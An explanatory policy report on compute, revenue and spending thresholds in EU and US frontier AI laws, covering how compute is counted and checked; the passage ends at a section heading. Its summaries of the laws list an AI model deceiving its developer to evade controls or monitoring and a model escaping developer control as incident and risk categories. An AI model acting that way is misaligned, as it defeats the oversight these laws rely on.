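# Setting and updating regulatory thresholds for AI disclosure, third-party assessment and incident reporting

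## What a regulatory threshold does and which AI laws use one

A regulatory threshold is a value of some measure above which a legal duty applies. Laws on advanced artificial intelligence use thresholds to determine which companies must publish safety information, admit outside assessors or report serious incidents to a government, and for which models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and members of the US House of Representatives have introduced a similar federal bill. All of them start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model.

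The laws concern general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which developers train on broad data and which can do many different tasks. US legislators had very large harms in mind. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word. European law also covers harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights,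 according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and company schemes by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### Why laws draw lines

AI models range gradually from less to more dangerous, with no natural break between the safe ones and the rest. A model that gives slightly better advice on growing a pathogen than last year's model, for example, is slightly more dangerous. But a legal duty, such as filing a report within 72 hours, either applies to a company or doesn't, so legislators who want it to apply to only some companies have to set a threshold somewhere in that range.

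A numerical threshold lets everyone know beforehand whom a law covers. Without one, a law could place the duty on anyone who develops a "dangerous" model. Each developer would then judge its own product, regulators would disagree with some of those judgments, and courts would settle the disputes, often after the harm had occurred. SB 53 lists points that a state department must weigh when it reviews the law's definitions. According to several of them, a threshold should let a developer tell early, if possible before training, whether the law will cover it, and the determination should be simple and verifiable by people outside the company.

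Any numerical threshold will misclassify some cases, because legislators cannot measure danger directly. They regulate a proxy instead, something measurable that tends to rise with danger, such as speed on a town street. A limit of 30 miles an hour penalizes a careful driver doing 34 on an empty road at dawn. This is over-inclusion, where the rule covers a case that poses little risk. The same limit permits a driver to do 28 past a school in fog. This is under-inclusion, where the rule leaves out a case that poses serious risk. If the council lowers the limit to 20, it covers the driver in the fog but also many more careful drivers at dawn. Raising the limit has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors at once, the council needs a better measure or a second one, such as time of day, which would let it set a lower limit during school hours.

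An over-inclusive threshold for AI models makes developers pay for risk frameworks, audits and reports on models that could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. Michelle Lopes Maldonado calls this cost a compliance tax in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. An under-inclusive threshold leaves dangerous models outside the rules meant for them. The California legislature knowingly accepted some under-inclusion in SB 53. It stated in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then call for further legislation. How much either error matters also depends on the duty. An unnecessary annual audit costs a developer a good deal more than an unnecessary web page, so a threshold that suits one duty may suit another badly.

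Crossing a threshold can create a presumption that the developer may contest. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and is therefore classified as a model with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and may include arguments against the classification, as the Commission's *Article 52* page explains. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure* states that the Commission can also designate a model without notice from the developer, once it becomes aware that the model presents systemic risks.

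EU officials can therefore correct both kinds of error case by case. The US state laws have no comparable procedure. California classifies a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, with no exceptions for weak models above that line or capable models just below it.

### How to count training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. The same letters sometimes stand for operations per second, a measure of computer speed, and CSIS describes the legal thresholds that way. But the laws count the total operations used in training, so a slow computer that runs for long enough will reach any threshold that a fast one reaches. The US laws count integer operations too, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

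A good estimate of training compute needs only the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets, and a token is a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. In training, the computer passes each token through the model to predict what comes next, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The usual formula therefore multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens and by six.

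training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the US one. European law therefore presumes that the model carries systemic risk, while California law does not count it as a frontier model. By the same arithmetic, Meta passed 10^25 operations after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training. To reach 10^26, it would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens, or train a model more than two and a half times as large on the same text. Developers choose the model's size and the amount of training text, at least approximately, before they start, which is why the EU can require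 notice as soon as a company knows that it will cross the threshold.

The formula leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which is usually a small addition but grows when a model processes long documents. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the estimate must then count only those. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, counting all of them overstates its compute twentyfold. The estimate also depends on the model's size and the amount of training data, but several leading developers publish neither, so outsiders have to guess at both.

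A developer can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the maximum speed of each, the running time and the share of that speed the chips achieved in practice. If a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and working at 40 percent of that rate, the total is about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, close to the figure for Meta's model. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act (2025) provides for both this method and the one based on the model's architecture.

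The state laws count the original training run toward the total, along with any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. A company that trains a model with just under 10^26 operations can therefore cross the threshold later if it improves the model with heavy reinforcement learning.

The EU also has a much lower threshold, which helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets it at 10^23 operations for models that generate language or turn text into images or video, and explains the figure as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. This is consistent with the formula, which gives about 17 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and 10^23 operations. Models above this threshold have lighter duties, mostly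 concerning documentation and copyright, and the heavier duties begin at 10^25 operations.

### What the duties require of a company

Disclosure means putting safety information on record, mostly in public. Under SB 53, every company that has trained a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases a new one. A smaller company's report need only give the company's website and a means of contact, along with the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A "large frontier developer", a company that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how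 it protects the trained parameters from theft and how it responds to incidents. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those same concerns permit.

SB 53 lists the topics a company's framework must cover but leaves the substance to the company, including the level of capability at which a model counts as dangerous. The company must then comply with the framework it publishes. John Bailey defends this design in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The weakness is that a company can satisfy the law by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

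Disclosure in the EU relies less on publication. Developers supply technical documentation to regulators and to the companies that build on their models. Article 55 of the AI Act, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them and reduce the risks they find. The tests must include adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour.

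Third-party assessment means that someone outside the company examines a model or the company's safety practices. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year for a compliance audit. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

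The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further for the biggest companies, requiring them to retain a federally licensed body to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months. The bill counts safeguards as adequate when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks only compliance can give a clean report to a company that faithfully follows a poor plan, but an assessor of adequacy has to fault the plan. California and New York require neither kind of examination, and large developers there only have to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The EU AI Act does not mandate third-party evaluation either, as CSIS points out, and makes the developer responsible for testing.

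Incident reporting means telling a government when something has gone wrong. The state laws call the event a critical safety incident and recognise four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
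- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The report is short and gives the date, a plain description of the event and why it qualifies. State law exempts these reports from public-records requests, and officials publish only anonymised totals. Companies of every size must report incidents once they have trained a frontier model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Otherwise it has 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

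### The laws side by side

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, introduced the US threshold of 10^26 operations. No model on the market had crossed it at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the states kept the threshold.

| Regime | Measure | Number | Duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Report training activities and safety-test results to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
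| EU AI Act | Training compute, as a rebuttable presumption | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | In force; these duties have applied since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute, then company revenue | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million a year | All frontier developers: transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days. Large ones: published framework and risk summaries | In force since 1 January 2026 |
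| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also register with the state | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit of large developers | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
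| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Training compute, then revenue and AI spending over 36 months | More than 10^26 operations; large: revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion; very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | All frontier developers: transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours. Large ones: framework, registration, annual audit. Very large ones: continuing assessment by a licensed outside body | Bill; introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and referred to two committees |

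Only two of these regimes bind developers in December 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*. Illinois's law starts the same day, but the framework and the audit, its most distinctive duty, are not required until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). No US developer has yet had to undergo an audit under a state frontier law, so there will be no evidence on how well such audits work for some time.

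The three state laws are similar because legislators borrowed from other states' laws. New York's original act set a $100 million minimum for a model's compute cost and also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's definitions. Illinois used the same definitions but required more than the other two states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the annual audit as the significant addition.

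Laws with the same thresholds can still expose different developers to fines. The main penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but it applies only to large frontier developers, as does the Illinois clause. A company that has trained a frontier model but has less than $500 million in revenue must publish transparency reports and report incidents in both states, yet these clauses provide no fine if it fails to. The revenue threshold therefore determines who has the heavier duties and also who faces the main fines for neglecting the lighter ones. The federal bill's penalties for transparency and reporting failures, up to $1 million a day for each violation, instead apply to frontier developers of any size.

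Outside the United States and China, binding duties on the companies that build models are rare. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

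The FRONTIER Act could change the American entries in the table. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill sets its own tiers of duties and would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. The threshold of 10^26 operations would remain because the bill also uses it, but the bill's two tests of revenue and spending would replace the $500 million revenue threshold.

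## The case for training compute as a first filter

A law meant to prevent catastrophes has to identify the models that need attention before anyone knows what those models can do. Defenders of compute thresholds argue that training compute suits this purpose because a developer knows the figure early and can't easily lower it without weakening the model. They want the threshold to serve as a first filter that selects a small group of models for testing. The test results would then be used to decide what safeguards each model needs.

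### The argument for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. It begins with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and its prediction errors. More compute reduces these errors along a fairly smooth curve. Models with smaller errors tend to do better on practical tasks, which makes them more useful to attackers and more widely relied on by everyone else. Each of these links is an imperfect correlation, so Heim and Koessler call compute only a very crude proxy for risk.

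A model's abilities can change abruptly even when its errors fall smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. Defenders of the filter see this as a reason to watch the largest models most closely, since they are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has tested for.

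Another advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas capability tests require a trained model. By the time testers find that a model can help with a weapon, its parameters already exist and can be stolen. A developer that knows its planned compute can tighten security before the run begins.

Training compute is also hard to game. If a law relied on a known test of dangerous abilities, a company could train its model to do badly on the test while keeping the abilities. By contrast, a company that cuts compute without improving its training methods gets a weaker model, which is probably also less dangerous. Better methods do lower the compute a given ability requires, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress across the field, which regulators can respond to by revising the threshold.

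Cost also keeps university laboratories and small companies from crossing a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations by accident. At a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. This protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $7 million seven years later.

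Critics who want laws to measure dangerous capabilities directly still need a way to choose which models developers should test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made this argument in the autumn of 2024, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a compute threshold. It argued that without a filter, every new model would need expensive evaluations, including thousands that foreseeably pose no risk of dangerous capabilities, and that startups would be least able to afford them. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release.

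*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that capability tests are also a shaky basis for deciding which models a law covers. Evaluators have no standard method, two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. The number of operations used to train a model is less open to dispute.

The case for training compute as a filter does not extend to small specialised models. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to look for toxic molecules, it generated tens of thousands in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler, whose case for the filter is limited to general-purpose models, doubt that a compute threshold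 works for specialised biological tools, because data quality matters more for these tools and many groups can afford the compute.

### Scrutiny first, safeguards later

Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more reversible the duty that depends on it should be. A compute threshold can justify making a company notify the government, evaluate its model and assess the risks. It can also justify a few precautions, such as strong security around the model's parameters, provided that the company may relax them if tests show the model to be harmless. Capability test results, rather than compute, should determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs.

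Regulators in other fields already work in two stages. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site more thoroughly only if it does. Transformer applies the same approach to AI, with testing for every model above the threshold and restrictions only for models whose test results justify them.

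The revoked executive order fits this design well because it mostly required companies to report. SB 53 also fits, because its safeguards depend on the capability levels each company sets in its framework. The EU AI Act is a harder case because developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must reduce systemic risks and protect the models against theft, regardless of test results. Heim and Koessler think the Act can still work as a filter if the codes of practice that spell out these duties vary the safeguards with test results, and if developers can contest the classification.

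### What goes into the total

The case for compute relies on it being easy to measure, but deciding what to count is harder than doing the arithmetic. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that the field has no agreed standard for this. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data.

Heim and Koessler want the law to count only pre-training compute. Researchers derived the scaling laws from pre-training compute, so there is no comparable evidence for a cumulative total. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent of pre-training compute, and at most about 14 percent among the large models they knew of. Companies also fine-tune the same model many times, so if fine-tuning counted, each new version would need a new count and perhaps new tests.

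The second of these reasons has weakened the most. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Transformer soon conceded that lawmakers might have to count the compute spent on reinforcement learning, or even on running the model. If a developer uses a large share of its compute after pre-training, a rule that ignores that share will understate the total and give companies a reason to shift more work to the later stages.

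Legislators have chosen to count cumulative training compute. Huxiu's legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reads SB 53's counting rule as part of an American move to regulate the training process itself. The federal FRONTIER Act would also count later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification". The House bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. That definition helps a company decide when to publish a new report, but is little help in deciding which extra training to count. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write more exact criteria.

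The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed rules for counting training compute. The count starts with a model's large pre-training run and treats everything the developer later does to the model as part of the same model, so a company can't restart it by renaming an improved version. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

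As a general rule, a developer must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The difficult cases mostly concern material that one model makes for another:

- **Synthetic data.** If a model generates training examples that the public can't obtain, the developer counts the compute used to generate them, including the rejects. A company that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts all 100. It need not count the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because nobody can reliably tell such data from other public text.
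- **Merged models.** A developer that combines the parameters of several models, or starts from an existing model's parameters, adds the compute that went into training them.
- **Distillation.** When a smaller model learns from a larger one, the developer leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.
- **Tests and experiments.** Safety evaluations don't count, and neither does exploratory research that only teaches the staff something. The training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning, is also exempt.

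The treatment of distillation leaves a large gap. Suppose a company has a model with a trillion parameters, trained with 10^26 operations, and uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private training text. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the text takes 2 × 10^24 operations. The company then trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the new text, which takes another 4.5 × 10^24. The total of 6.5 × 10^24 is below the EU threshold, although the smaller model learned from one trained with ten times the threshold amount. Counting the larger model's training would close the gap, but it would also put very small models over the threshold even if they had learned only a narrow skill from a large one.

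The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute if the developer believes the result is accurate within 30 percent. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 operations when the true figure is slightly above 10^25.

### A modified model under different rules

When one company alters another's model, a regulator has to decide who is responsible for the result. SB 1047 would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. A covered model fine-tuned with more than that would have counted as a new covered model, and one fine-tuned with less as a derivative of the original.

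Under the European Commission's rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The limit is relative because training on a given amount of new text takes more compute in a larger model, so the same change could exceed a fixed limit in a large model but not in a small one. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies. This is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for originals with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

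A company whose changes to an ordinary general-purpose model cross the limit need only document those changes and the data it used for them. If the original model carried systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified version does too. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties, because the original developer could not have foreseen such a large change when it assessed its model.

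Suppose Company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and releases its parameters for anyone to download. Company B then improves the model's reasoning with 2.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which would cost about $18 million at the 2024 price above.

| Rule | Comparison | Is Company B covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, with the US threshold | 8 × 10^25 against 10^26 | No |
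| Original run plus modifications, as in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | 1.05 × 10^26 against 10^26 | Yes |
| EU one-third rule, if B knows A's figure | 2.5 × 10^25 against 2.7 × 10^25 | No |
| EU fixed limit, if B can't find out or estimate A's figure | 2.5 × 10^25 against 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |

The American answer assumes that a company that modifies another company's model has "trained" it. The FRONTIER Act counts modifications that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model" and doesn't require that model to be the developer's own. A regulator or court might read the clause more narrowly.

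The two European answers differ only in whether Company B knows how much compute Company A used. If Company A keeps that figure secret, Company B's limit falls to an eighth of what it would otherwise be. In practice B can often estimate the figure, because it has the model's parameters and needs only a rough idea of how much text A used. When the European Commission wrote the rule, it expected few modifications to reach the one-third mark, and it presents the rule as a provision for the future. For now, most companies that adapt a powerful model have no provider's duties under the Act. This is true even if they remove the model's safeguards, because doing that takes very little compute.

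### How far a regulator can check the figure

Regulators have so far relied on what developers tell them. The EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical means of confirming a reported compute figure, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The paper reviews 20 mechanisms that governments might use and rates each on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative.

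Cloud companies' billing records are the most practical source for checking a developer's reported compute. These companies already log which chips a customer used and for how long, and can share the totals without revealing the customer's code or data. The totals set an upper limit on compute. For example, a company that rents 10,000 chips for 100 days, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, can perform at most 8.6 × 10^25 operations on them, which is below 10^26. To stay under 10^25, it would have to run the chips at less than 12 percent of their top speed, whereas the European Commission assumes 50 percent in its worked examples. If all that time had gone into one model, a regulator would doubt a report of 9 × 10^24.

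But a cloud bill doesn't show how many models the chips trained, or how much of the time went on experiments and safety tests that the EU doesn't count. It also covers only one cloud company, and a customer can spread its work over several. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, where no outside supplier keeps a record.

Software that recognises AI training from patterns of power use and network traffic could provide some of this information. Ansari reports that such software has identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. The customers in those trials were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who are. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster of chips, but other evidence is needed to tell whether it is training AI or running something else, such as a climate simulation.

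The most direct check would be a meter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's low-level software. Ansari thinks regulators could adapt these counters for companies that cooperate. But he cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a tamper-resistant meter, and that wide adoption would take about 4 more years. Even if work had started in early 2026, regulators could not have relied on such meters before the second half of 2031.

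Transformer considers secret training very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of exposure. That argument is persuasive about outright fraud by large companies with many employees. It is less persuasive about favourable accounting, where a company describes a costly batch of training as a failed experiment or publishes a synthetic dataset so that the compute behind it no longer counts. Chip meters would not catch this because they don't show what the operations were for, so an official would need the developer's internal records.

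Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the requests show the office expects developers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

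### Contesting the presumption in the EU

A developer has to estimate its total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations, the developer has two weeks from then to notify the Commission, possibly months before the model exists. If the estimate is lower, the developer must track its compute throughout the model's life, including after release, in case later training takes the total over the threshold. The notice goes to a dedicated AI Office mailbox, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the developer arrived at it.

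To contest the classification in that notice, the developer in practice has to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced models available, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecast results if training isn't finished. It also strongly advises developers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's size, data, training methods and expected use of tools.

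A developer can't avoid the category through good safeguards, such as a promise to block dangerous requests, because in the Commission's view the underlying risk remains and the developer must keep managing it. Classification at the filter stage therefore depends on what the model can do, much as Heim and Koessler recommend.

The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission decides. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also weighs how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the case is easier to make for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than for one at 9 × 10^25. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft of its decision, hear its reply and let it see the file. It must also give reasons for its final decision.

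The heavier duties apply while the Commission considers the case, so a developer cannot delay them by filing a weak argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision or later designate the model on other grounds. A developer that never notified the Commission risks a fine, and its duties date back to when the model first met the condition.

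Because the comparison is with the most advanced models at the time of notification, the same model becomes easier to exempt as others overtake it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 operations within months, while the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold. If the threshold catches that many models, much of the filtering has to happen through exemptions, one developer at a time. Each application needs the kind of capability evidence that a compute threshold was supposed to spare developers of harmless models from providing.

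## The case for thresholds on company size and spending

A regulator that relies on training compute has to sort models one at a time, and some critics would rather regulate the companies that build them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan set out this view at length. Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Under entity-based regulation, a law covers a developer because of some fact about the company, such as how much it spends on AI, and the duties apply to the company's risky activities as a whole.

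### Risks that come from the company

Some of the dangers Ball and Ramakrishnan describe have little to do with the features of any model. A developer might guard a new training method so carelessly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or it might quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent such failures. Rules about how a company handles its models would not address these problems.

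Other risks arise when a company uses several models together. Suppose a developer's best model is a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and the developer also has a much weaker model trained on non-public data about biological threats. Each might be fairly safe alone, but an agent that can consult the weaker model might not be. Developers also run many small models in parallel on one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

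They compare AI developers with banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's products can suddenly become risky if the bank's processes fail, so American law regulates many financial firms as firms, with duties that depend partly on their size. They argue that a widely used AI system also needs continuous attention because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it.

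Entity-based regulation also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, so someone has to decide how much change is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in the systems it is training, storing or running. The company would also report whenever it made a decision likely to raise capability or risk substantially, whether or not it called the result a new model. SB 53's confidential summaries of risks from internal use already work somewhat like this.

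The July 2025 version of SB 53 came closer to the entity-based design. It required a developer that had trained one model above 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports for all the general-purpose models it released, including small ones. By September, after objections, amendments had limited the bill to models above the threshold. The enacted law requires large developers to describe company-wide matters such as internal governance, but only in a framework for their frontier models.

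### Why money might be a steadier measure

A developer can change its training methods within months, for example by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, but its budget and place in the industry change more slowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer revisions than a compute threshold and to be easier for legislators without technical training to follow.

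A company-wide spending total also makes some accounting questions less important. Under a compute threshold, a regulator has to decide whether operations used in a failed training run count towards the finished model. If a company uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, the regulator must also decide whether a smaller model built on that design is therefore covered too. A spending total includes the money for all this work, whichever model it was for. Models that keep learning after release would still be hard to account for, since an accountant would have to separate research costs from the ordinary cost of serving customers.

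The sample law in the paper covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Counting planned spending gives early notice, much as estimating compute before training does. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure only as an illustration. They also consider counting just compute spending, or combining a spending test with a compute test.

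### Training cost: the tests that legislators dropped

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied its cost threshold to individual models. It would have covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the developer would have made a reasonable estimate of the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain the cost threshold as a response to critics who expected falling prices to bring many ordinary models over the compute threshold.

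A fixed cost limit is equivalent to a compute threshold that rises as computation gets cheaper. At the price Heim and Koessler used, $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024, so the cost test was already harder to meet than the compute test. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the same sum pays for about 2.9 × 10^26 operations after 2.1 years and 5.7 × 10^26 after 4.2 years. The limit continues to single out the biggest spenders, but a new model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would fall outside the law after a few years, even if it were as dangerous as one the law had covered earlier.

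New York's original RAISE Act also applied a cost test to the developer. The New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B* defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. When Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected to its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost test with California's revenue test.

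New York's amended RAISE Act no longer covers companies that spend heavily before they have many sales, but it does cover some companies that the original missed, such as a rich company that trains a single model just above 10^26 operations for less than $100 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the change as narrowing the group of large developers, which is only partly true.

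### Revenue and spending tests in current laws and bills

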